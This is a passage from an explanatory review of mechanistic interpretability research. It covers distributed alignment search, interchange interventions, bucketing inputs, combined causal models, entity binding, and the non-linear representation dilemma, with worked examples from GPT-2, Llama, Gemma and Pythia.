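None of the methods found the carried one convincingly. The scores for Gemma-2, the other model tested on addition, were at chance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with Boundless DAS on four-digit addition, using pairs of problems in which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The scores were similarly low on the problems used to choose among training runs, so the failure was not a good fit that didn't generalise.

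These models may not use a carried one at all. People learn at school to carry the one when they add, but a network can get the right sum in other ways. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the models might represent the carried one in a form that no rotation can isolate.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a shared task that invited researchers to beat the benchmark's results. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training, which raised the best-layer score for a city's country from 64% to 79% in Llama. But the version they tried on addition scored 65%, the same as before. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear map may find variables that the network does not have.

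### Where neurons are enough

DAS beats a mask on the original dimensions in most of these tests, which suggests that changing the basis (the set of directions used to describe an activation) is usually worthwhile. However, the benchmark's original dimensions are mostly residual stream dimensions, not neurons inside MLP blocks.

If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the network would compute essentially the same thing, so we have little reason to expect training to align variables with the stream's individual dimensions. MLP neurons are different. We could still rotate their outputs after the nonlinearity, but the network applies the nonlinearity to each original neuron separately.

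Arora and colleagues tested whether the choice of units matters, using the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". They ranked units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for "are" over "is" survived. To preserve the same share of this preference, they needed about a hundred times fewer MLP neurons than dimensions of the MLP blocks' outputs.

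With a standard method of estimating influence, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but a more accurate method closed the gap. About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. Neurons also have the advantage of being actual parts of the network, whereas an SAE's imperfect reconstruction leaves some of the activations unexplained.

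Finding a small set of units that controls a behaviour does not always require a change of basis. But a set of 200 neurons is not itself a high-level variable. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. To claim that some of these neurons jointly carry "the subject is plural", researchers would still have to swap their activations as a group and check the results against a high-level model. The circuit-size results come from four simple sentence templates, so they may not hold for more complex behaviour.

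### Discovering variables without a proposed model

All the searches above need somebody to propose a high-level model first. That requirement is reasonable for addition but much harder to meet for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the variables from the network's activations alone.

They assume that many low-level variables affect one another through a small number of hidden factors. The hand-built same-or-different network has this structure. The table shows which neurons in its first hidden layer affect the four neurons in its second, $g_1$ to $g_4$.

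| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are twelve connections, but two factors account for all of them. One takes input from $h_1$ and $h_2$ and affects $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. The other takes input from $h_3$ and $h_4$ and affects $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_4$. These are the differences $d_1$ and $d_2$, which show whether each pair of objects matches. In general, if $A_{ij}$ is 1 when variable $i$ affects variable $j$, the assumption is that

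$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m} \left(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\right)$$

Here $Q_{ik}$ is 1 if variable $i$ feeds into factor $k$, and $R_{jk}$ is 1 if factor $k$ affects variable $j$. The symbols $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "and" and "or", so $i$ affects $j$ if at least one factor connects them. The matrix has low rank when the number of factors, $m$, is smaller than the number of variables.

Several sets of factors could explain the same connections, so Saulus and colleagues add an anchor assumption. Every factor must have at least one variable that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one variable that it alone affects. In the example, $h_1$ and $g_3$ are anchors for the first factor, and $h_3$ and $g_4$ are anchors for the second. The anchor assumption is weaker than constructive abstraction, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ can depend on both factors.

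Under these and some standard assumptions, Saulus and colleagues prove that the pattern of connections determines the factors' place in the network, apart from their order, and that a causal model over the factors is an abstraction of the low-level system. The data do not determine a factor's scale, so "the pair differs" and "the pair matches" would be equally good versions of the same factor.

The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in simulations where the true factors were recoverable up to a change of scale. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. The obvious method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The researchers fitted three factors to the activations, and one had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility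 by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. That was still higher than the match with irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7, which scored at most 0.14. The networks may have used a shortcut instead of the obvious method.

This is a promising result for a network of 96 neurons, but the method is far from usable on a language model. It requires the researcher to know the number of factors in advance. The low-rank assumption may also be harder to satisfy than the example suggests, because almost every weight in a trained network is nonzero. Almost every neuron therefore has some effect on every neuron in the next layer, and the method needs a criterion for which connections are strong enough to count. The evidence from the divisibility networks is also only correlational, since Saulus and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether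 intervening on a learned factor changes a network's output as predicted. Until that is tested, a learned factor is a candidate variable, and a researcher could test it with the same interchange interventions used for variables that people propose.

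## Repairing a high-level model that fits only some inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that if 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the high-level model could be mostly right or completely misleading. The failures may be noise that no better model would remove, or they may come from looking in the wrong part of the network. But if the model is right for some inputs and wrong for others, the failures are evidence about a missing variable.

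Sorting the inputs by which swaps succeed helps to show whether failures are random or confined to swaps involving particular inputs. Suppose a researcher tries swaps between all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, and 70% of the pairs work in both directions. If the failures are random, the largest group in which every swap works will probably contain about 15 inputs. If swaps instead work between any two of 84 inputs and fail whenever they involve one of the other 16, the success rate is still about 70%, but the largest group has 84 inputs, and the researcher can ask what the other 16 have in common.

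A faulty alignment can produce a similar pattern. In the same-or-different network, aligning B2 with only one of its two neurons, $h_3$, gave an accuracy of 69%. Exchanges among the second pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) all work, while every exchange with (0, 1) fails in at least one direction. Only that pair activates the other neuron, $h_4$, so the failures indicate that the alignment is missing $h_4$, and the algorithm needs no repair.

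If a part of the network has no effect on the output, swapping it never changes the answer. That counts as a success whenever the two inputs have the same value of the proposed variable, so the inputs will still tend to sort neatly into one group for each value. A high score within a group means little unless the high-level model predicts that some of the swaps there will change the answer.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

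Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this kind of sorting into a method. Their simplest test uses GPT-2 small, an early language model that they fine-tuned on a logic puzzle. The model reads six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and has to output the truth value of

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where $o_1$ means that $t_2$ and $t_4$ differ, $o_2$ that $t_0$ and $t_5$ differ, and $o_3$ that $t_1$ and $t_3$ match. The formula $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$ always gives the same answer, so the model's outputs cannot show which one it uses. The method has four steps.

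1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the explanation and not against the network. GPT-2 small was right 99.7% of the time.
2. Propose a high-level variable and find a candidate location for it. Li and colleagues deliberately proposed only the answer, $o_5$. Distributed alignment search found it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, but also found an earlier location with an accuracy of about 78%.
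3. Draw a graph that connects two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. Look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, then remove it and look again. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so a program grows groups outwards from the ten best-connected inputs.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs. The classifier can use properties that a person has labelled, such as the value of $o_1$, or SAE features from inside the network.

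In the main bucket, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is always false, so the answer depends only on $o_3$. A location that carries $o_3$ therefore looks as if it carries the answer.

This explains the 78% well. Let $o_4$ stand for $o_1 \wedge o_2$. If the location carries only $o_3$, the network outputs "true" after a swap when $o_4$ is true on the base input or $o_3$ is true on the source. Under the hypothesis, the network should output the source's answer, so the hypothesis fails only when the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs have different values of $o_4$. Each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true half the time, so the failure rate should be ½ × ⅜, or about 19%, and the accuracy should be about 81%.

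Swaps also worked inside the second bucket, but that success is uninformative. Because $o_4$ was always true there, every answer was "true" whatever value of $o_3$ the researcher inserted.

Li and colleagues then added $o_4$ to the high-level model and repeated the process. They found one location that carried $o_4$ almost perfectly and an earlier one that carried it only partly. When they sorted the inputs for the earlier location, $o_1$ was always false in one bucket, which suggested that $o_1$ was another missing variable. The final model computes $o_4$ from $o_1$ and $o_2$, then combines it with $o_3$, so the network appears to use the first formula rather than its equivalent. This is an improvement on a score of 78%, though it was easier because they already knew which properties to compare with the buckets.

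A test on factual recall was less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that carry a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. The directions they found scored only 14% on new pairs. Sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities. Accuracy was about 98% in each bucket, but most other swaps failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions preserve some structure within a language but don't represent language in general.

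But swapping directions that had no effect would produce the same buckets, because two English-speaking cities have the same right answer. A classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy on new inputs, but it could do so just by recognising the language. The sorting shows where the hypothesis fails, but not that it holds for English or Spanish.

### Combining several simple models

Bucketing shows which inputs one high-level model fits, and Pîslar and colleagues extend this by assigning different inputs to different models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and tested high-level models whose intermediate variable was one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Suppose the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source input is 3 + 9 + 7. Replacing the base's X with the source's should change the answer from 14 to 13, while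 replacing its X + Y should change the answer to 20.

Each number could be swapped separately up to layer 4 of the network's 12 layers, but by layer 11 only the complete sum could be swapped. In between, the high-level models that used a single number or a partial sum were each right only some of the time. This may be because by layer 7 the network has added X and Y on some inputs but not others, so no single model describes the layer.

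A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses one simple model for each. For example, if $\Delta_1$ is the group of inputs on which the network adds X and Y first, the variable for their sum is

$$P_{XY} = \begin{cases} X + Y & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_1 \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the variable is inactive. Inputs that none of the informative models fits go to a trivial model, whose only middle variable is the answer. That model is always accurate in this experiment, but it explains nothing about how the network finds the answer.

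Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. Strength trades off against faithfulness, which they measure by interchange intervention accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, and using the X + Y model for all of them instead raises strength to its maximum but lowers faithfulness. The researcher chooses a minimum accuracy, and a program assigns as many inputs as it can to informative models while keeping accuracy at or above that minimum.

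The gains were largest when the required accuracy was high. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y). It might work out the brackets first or apply the outer negation to each part separately. When perfect faithfulness was required at layer 10, one pair of models together covered 88% of the expressions, while the individual models covered less than half. When the required accuracy was 80%, every individual model covered all the expressions, so combining them added nothing.

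Some of this gain is guaranteed, because the program starts with the model that covers the most inputs and each further model can only add to the total. The accuracy is also measured only on swaps between inputs in the same group. Pîslar and colleagues built and scored the groups on the same inputs, and they don't give a rule for which inputs belong to which group. They had no new inputs to test, since the 64 expressions were all the possible ones, but a short rule would have been better evidence that the network has different computational states.

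### How models retrieve entities from a prompt

Language models often have to track which things in a prompt belong together, such as a person and the food they love. Researchers call this binding. Earlier studies suggested that models retrieve bound entities by position. If Tim appears in the fourth clause, for example, a model asked what Tim loves would identify that position and retrieve the food from it.

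Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account with pairs of prompts like these.

| | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

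Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the base run. If the copied state carries the position of the relevant clause, which is the second, the answer should change from "tea" to "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", which they call the lexical mechanism, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the base prompt. In a third, reflexive mechanism, the state carries a pointer to the answer itself, so the model should find "pie" in the base prompt and output it.

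The reflexive mechanism makes sense because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", because "tea" comes later. A model therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name marked with "tea", but it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and follow it back.

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the researchers had copied the finished answer. To check, they changed the source's answer to "cod", which the base prompt did not contain. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the layer they were studying, but it did when they patched the next one. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base prompt, rather than the answer itself.

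In prompts with 20 groups of entities, the position signal almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the signal still indicated an approximate position. Several earlier studies had used only two or three groups, too few to reveal the problem.

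Li and colleagues used this case to test whether bucketing could find the same failure automatically. With ten groups and the position-only model, swaps worked in both directions for just 24% of pairs. The main bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one. On new prompts, a classifier that used only the group's number classified inputs with 90% accuracy, and one that used SAE features reached 98%. The high scores are informative here because swapping between different positions should change the answer.

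Gur-Arieh and colleagues repaired the position-only model by letting all three mechanisms contribute to every answer. The combined model gives the entity in group $i$ a score of

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width that depends on $i_P$. The other two terms each add weight to a single group. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues performed 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and kept 15% of the combinations for the final test.

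The table shows how closely several versions matched Gemma-2-2B's probabilities for answers that came first, second or third in their group. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

| High-level model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All entities equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
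| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All except lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All except reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The original account, in a strict version that put all the probability on one group, did worse than treating all the entities as equally likely. Spreading the probability over nearby groups raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.76 without adding a mechanism. Adding the other two mechanisms raised it to 0.95. A repair can therefore change the rule for an existing variable as well as add new variables.

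The last two rows are good evidence that the added mechanisms are real. Removing the reflexive mechanism does the most damage when the answer comes first in its group, where the lexical mechanism should be unavailable, and removing the lexical mechanism does the most damage when the answer comes last.

The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the combined formula to only two of them. Varying the wording of the clauses made little difference. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler text, however, weakened the lexical mechanism and made the position signal more blurred.

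The mixture may also depend on the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds a similar blur around the relevant position when a prompt removes an object from a box, but much less when the prompt includes two solved examples. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that newer frontier models may bind entities in more sophisticated ways, because they can perform a task that the models it examined could not.

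### Two models of adding months

Sometimes two competing high-level models both give the right answer on every input. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama's vectors for the months form a circle, so it might rotate six steps from August to February. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

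Swaps between month questions and ordinary sums can test whether Llama rotates around a circle of months or first computes an ordinary sum. The researchers copied the layer 18 state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, along directions they had found with distributed alignment search. If Llama had rotated around the circle, the copied state would contain February, not 14. In over 60% of such swaps, Llama output the ordinary sum, such as 14, or, strangely, the sum plus 100, such as 114. It never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers, so Llama had not yet removed the extra 12 months. In the other direction, copying the state for 6 + 8 into a month question made Llama answer "February".

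Evidence from individual neurons supports the same conclusion. The researchers identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP block whose responses to sums repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 12. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 81% to 37% on questions about the next 12 months. Disabling all the other neurons in the block left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on the month questions.

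The addition model also helps explain Llama's mistakes. Llama was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count went past December. A rotation does not explain this difference. When the researchers copied states from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the correct sum still appeared 63% of the time. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from converting the sum to a month, a step the researchers did not analyse.

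The evidence is weaker for weekdays. To make the swaps fit, the researchers had to count Monday as 5. When they adjusted the repeating patterns directly in another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 fit best, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also studied only one model, so other models may use a different method.

### Adding variables until anything fits

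A model with enough freedom can fit any result, and choosing a new number for Monday is a small example of this danger. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output leaves a causal model as faithful as before, so accuracy cannot be used to rule out a useless variable. Putting every input in its own bucket would also leave no failed swaps.

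Testing on held-out inputs, meaning inputs not used to build the model, limits this. In the example with random failures, swaps happened to work between all the inputs in a group of about 15. No rule for recognising those inputs would help with new ones, so accuracy on new inputs would fall back to about 70%. The test is fair only if the rule assigns each new input to a bucket before anyone sees whether its swaps succeed. Li and colleagues' classifiers do this. The held-out test in *Mixing Mechanisms* is easier to pass, because the held-out combinations of positions used the same templates as the rest and differed only slightly from combinations used for fitting.

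Testing on held-out inputs does not fully guard against a spurious fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that very flexible alignment maps can fit an algorithm even to networks that do not solve the task, when accuracy is measured on held-out inputs.

Some mistakes can't be found by testing new inputs, however many we try. In one of the systems that Méloux and colleagues built, $x$ determines $m$ by the rule $m = 2x + 1$, and $m$ determines $y$ by the rule $y = 1.5m + 0.5$. One false explanation is that $x$ determines $y$ directly, by the rule $y = 3x + 2$. This gives the same $y$ as the real system for every value of $x$. When $x$ is 1, for example, $m$ is 3 and both give $y = 5$. But if we keep $x$ at 1 and set $m$ to 5, the real system gives 8, while the false explanation still predicts 5.

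A repaired model therefore needs to predict the effects of new kinds of intervention as well as behaviour on new inputs. The swaps between month questions and sums were a stronger test than new inputs alone, because the researchers had trained the alignment for each task separately.

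## Whether a well-fitting abstraction says anything about the network

An interchange intervention may have the predicted effect because of the alignment map rather than the network. A rotation only changes the basis used to describe the activations, but a more flexible map can carry out part of the algorithm itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter and colleagues) proves that an unrestricted map can align almost any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

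A very small network shows how this can happen. It takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, stores them in two hidden neurons, $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b$, and outputs $h_1$. Suppose somebody claims that it uses a roundabout algorithm:

$$P = a \oplus b, \qquad \text{output} = P \oplus b$$

The symbol $\oplus$ is XOR. The algorithm always outputs $a$, as the network does, but the network never compares $a$ with $b$.

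The map from $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(h_1 \oplus h_2,\ h_2)$ gives the values of $P$ and $b$. It is reversible, so the theory allows it. On the base input (1, 0), $P$ is 1, and on the source input (1, 1), $P$ is 0. Replacing the base's $P$ with the source's gives $P = 0$ and $b = 0$. Reversing the map gives $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the network outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, but only the map compares $h_1$ with $h_2$.

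No rotation could do this. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the output counts as 1 when $h_1$ is above ½. The algorithm predicts 1 for the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each swap has to raise $h_1$ by more than ½. In a linear swap, the effect of the source (1, 1) is the sum of those two effects, so it would raise $h_1$ by more than 1, giving an output of 1 where the algorithm predicts 0.

### The theorem and its assumptions

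The theorem has five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as the possible prompts to a language model do.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
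5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these assumptions, each layer has a reversible map that makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts, including interventions that swap several variables at once.

The proof builds the maps one layer at a time. Since every input produces different activations, a map can in effect look up the input and compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. It puts those values in their own coordinates and keeps the rest of the information in a spare coordinate. A swap then creates a new combination of coordinates. Some setting of the activations leads to the output the algorithm predicts for this combination, so the inverse map only has to send the combination to that setting. The inputs can be listed, so the combinations can be too, and there are enough settings to give each combination a different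 one.

In the two-bit network, $b$ is the spare coordinate. If the hidden layer had discarded $b$, no map could have computed $P$.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden state, because some tokens may then never be the most probable, though this seems to be rare in practice. A more important limitation is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

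### Fitting algorithms to random networks

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network to see whether such maps can be learned. They tried it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The high-level model had one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or are reversed the second time.

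The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after training. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers. This is possible because every scored run passes through the map, which can move the activations to a point where the model outputs the right name.

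As training progressed, simpler maps could fit the algorithm. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the trained model represents the order of the names linearly, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may be learning some of the task.

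Sutter et al. know of no principled way to decide how complex the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables may be. This is the dilemma in the title of their paper, "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma". Restricting the map to rotations could miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but removing the restriction makes it too easy to pass the test of whether the network implements the algorithm.

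In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to decide whether a central pair of objects matches and at least one of two other pairs also matches. Algorithm A checks the central pair together with each of the others, then checks whether either combination succeeded. Algorithm B checks the central pair once, and separately checks whether either of the others matches. The researchers trained one network to use A and another to use B, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each network. They then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table shows the approximate accuracy at the layer they had trained.

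| Network | Map | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to use A | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| Trained to use A | Nonlinear | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Trained to use B | Rotation | 65% | 100% |
| Trained to use B | Nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, but the nonlinear maps could not. This is good evidence for using rotations when a network encodes its variables linearly, though the researchers had trained these networks to keep the variables in separate neurons.

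### A misleading rotation

Restricting the map to rotations does not completely remove the problem. Suppose a network has to report the sign of $v$, which is either 1 or −1. Neurons $c$ and $d$ both carry $v$, but only $c$ affects the output. Neuron $e$ is zero on every input. The network answers "positive" when $c + 3e$ is above zero, so changing $e$ could change the answer.

A researcher looks for $v$ in $d$ and $e$ and swaps along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $v = 1$ on the base and $v = -1$ on the source, the two inputs differ by −2 in $d$ and are equal in $e$. The swap splits this difference between the two neurons, changing each by −1. This makes $c + 3e$ equal to −2, so the network outputs "negative", as the hypothesis predicts. The reverse swap also gives the predicted output, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the network always computes its output through $c$ in ordinary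 use.

Copying both neurons in full exposes the error, because $e$ then stays at zero and the answer does not change. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called such effects "interpretability illusions". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluations, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation.

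### Several explanations of one network

The two-bit network has at least two valid explanations, the roundabout algorithm and the plain statement that it copies $a$. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that this is a general difficulty. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found multiple incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. This happened whether researchers first looked for a circuit and then interpreted it, or started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. A single algorithm could also align with different parts of the same network.

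One cause is redundancy. Suppose a network stores two copies of $a$ and outputs the larger. Either copy is enough to reproduce the output, so an explanation that mentions only the first copy and one that mentions only the second will both pass a test that disables everything else. Disabling just one copy would suggest that the disabled copy does nothing.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the estimates in statistics. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error, $D$. The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

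$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn at random from the set, such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?" The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie, more data will not separate them. The researcher has to ask more discriminating questions or permit fewer explanations.

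The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance.

Random neural networks can produce similar findings. Méloux and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using activations from the language model BERT. It beat guessing at every layer. They then repeated the search on 20 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

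$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

By this standard, no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random ones. A random network scrambles the words of a review but may still preserve them, so a probe can use them to recognise a positive review. The middle layers did pass when the test used parts of speech instead of sentiment. The final layers of a Pythia model passed for the locations of places, in a version of the test that kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers.

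With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under 5%, so a result misses the usual 5% threshold if even one random network does as well as the trained one. A larger set would make the test more sensitive. But Méloux and colleagues regard beating random networks as a very low bar. A trained network can pass the test for many reasons besides using the proposed algorithm.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

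The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that simple theories of computation are trivial because, with enough freedom in matching physical states to computational ones, almost anything carries out almost any computation. A common response was to require the match to respect causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because interchange interventions already include that requirement.

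Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless count such a network as implementing the algorithm. If the map works, we can use it to change the network's state so that the output changes as the algorithm predicts, and an interventionist can't ask much more of a causal claim about one fixed set of inputs. But people who have seen a small sample of a model's behaviour usually also want to understand the rest of its behaviour, what further training will do, or how the model handles a task whose boundaries are vague. A map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with any of these.

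The results for indirect object identification support this reply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even their complex maps failed on the largest Pythia model with random weights. On the trained version, the nonlinear map still fitted perfectly and the rotation fitted reasonably well.

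Prediction on new inputs is not always a demanding test. In the same-or-different task, the objects are random vectors, so practically every test input contains objects that were not used to fit the map. The most complex maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. The nonlinear maps that failed to distinguish algorithm A from algorithm B were also tested on new objects. New examples of the same kind may not be enough, and the test inputs may have to differ from the old ones in some more important way.

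### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

If a high-level model describes how a network gets answers right, it should help predict when the network will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used five tasks for which earlier work had found at least part of a high-level model, and changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as replacing dollars with another currency. They then tried to predict which of Llama's answers would be right.

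Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows.

1. Find the directions that carry a high-level variable, using distributed alignment search on familiar prompts.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record the activation along those directions.
3. Insert it into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the output is what the high-level model predicts. The higher this share, the more likely the answer to the unfamiliar prompt is to be right.

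The method needs no examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared it with two others. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gave to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to recognise right answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence column uses the best of four versions.

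| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object | Language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall | Solved examples | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Added distractor | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
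| Following an instruction | Rewording | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Huang and colleagues tried ten such changes, and counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of them. The probe had done better on familiar price questions, at 0.96 against 0.91. It had presumably learned a pattern that correlated with right answers in dollars but had little to do with how the model reached them.

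Intervening and checking the result was much more reliable than classifying the activations, even with a probe trained on the same causal directions. That probe also dropped from 0.96 to 0.69 when the currency changed.

Higher interchange intervention accuracy usually went with better predictions on familiar inputs, but not once the accuracy was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had almost perfect accuracy and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. An explanation can therefore score perfectly on interchange interventions and still leave out the step where the model goes wrong.

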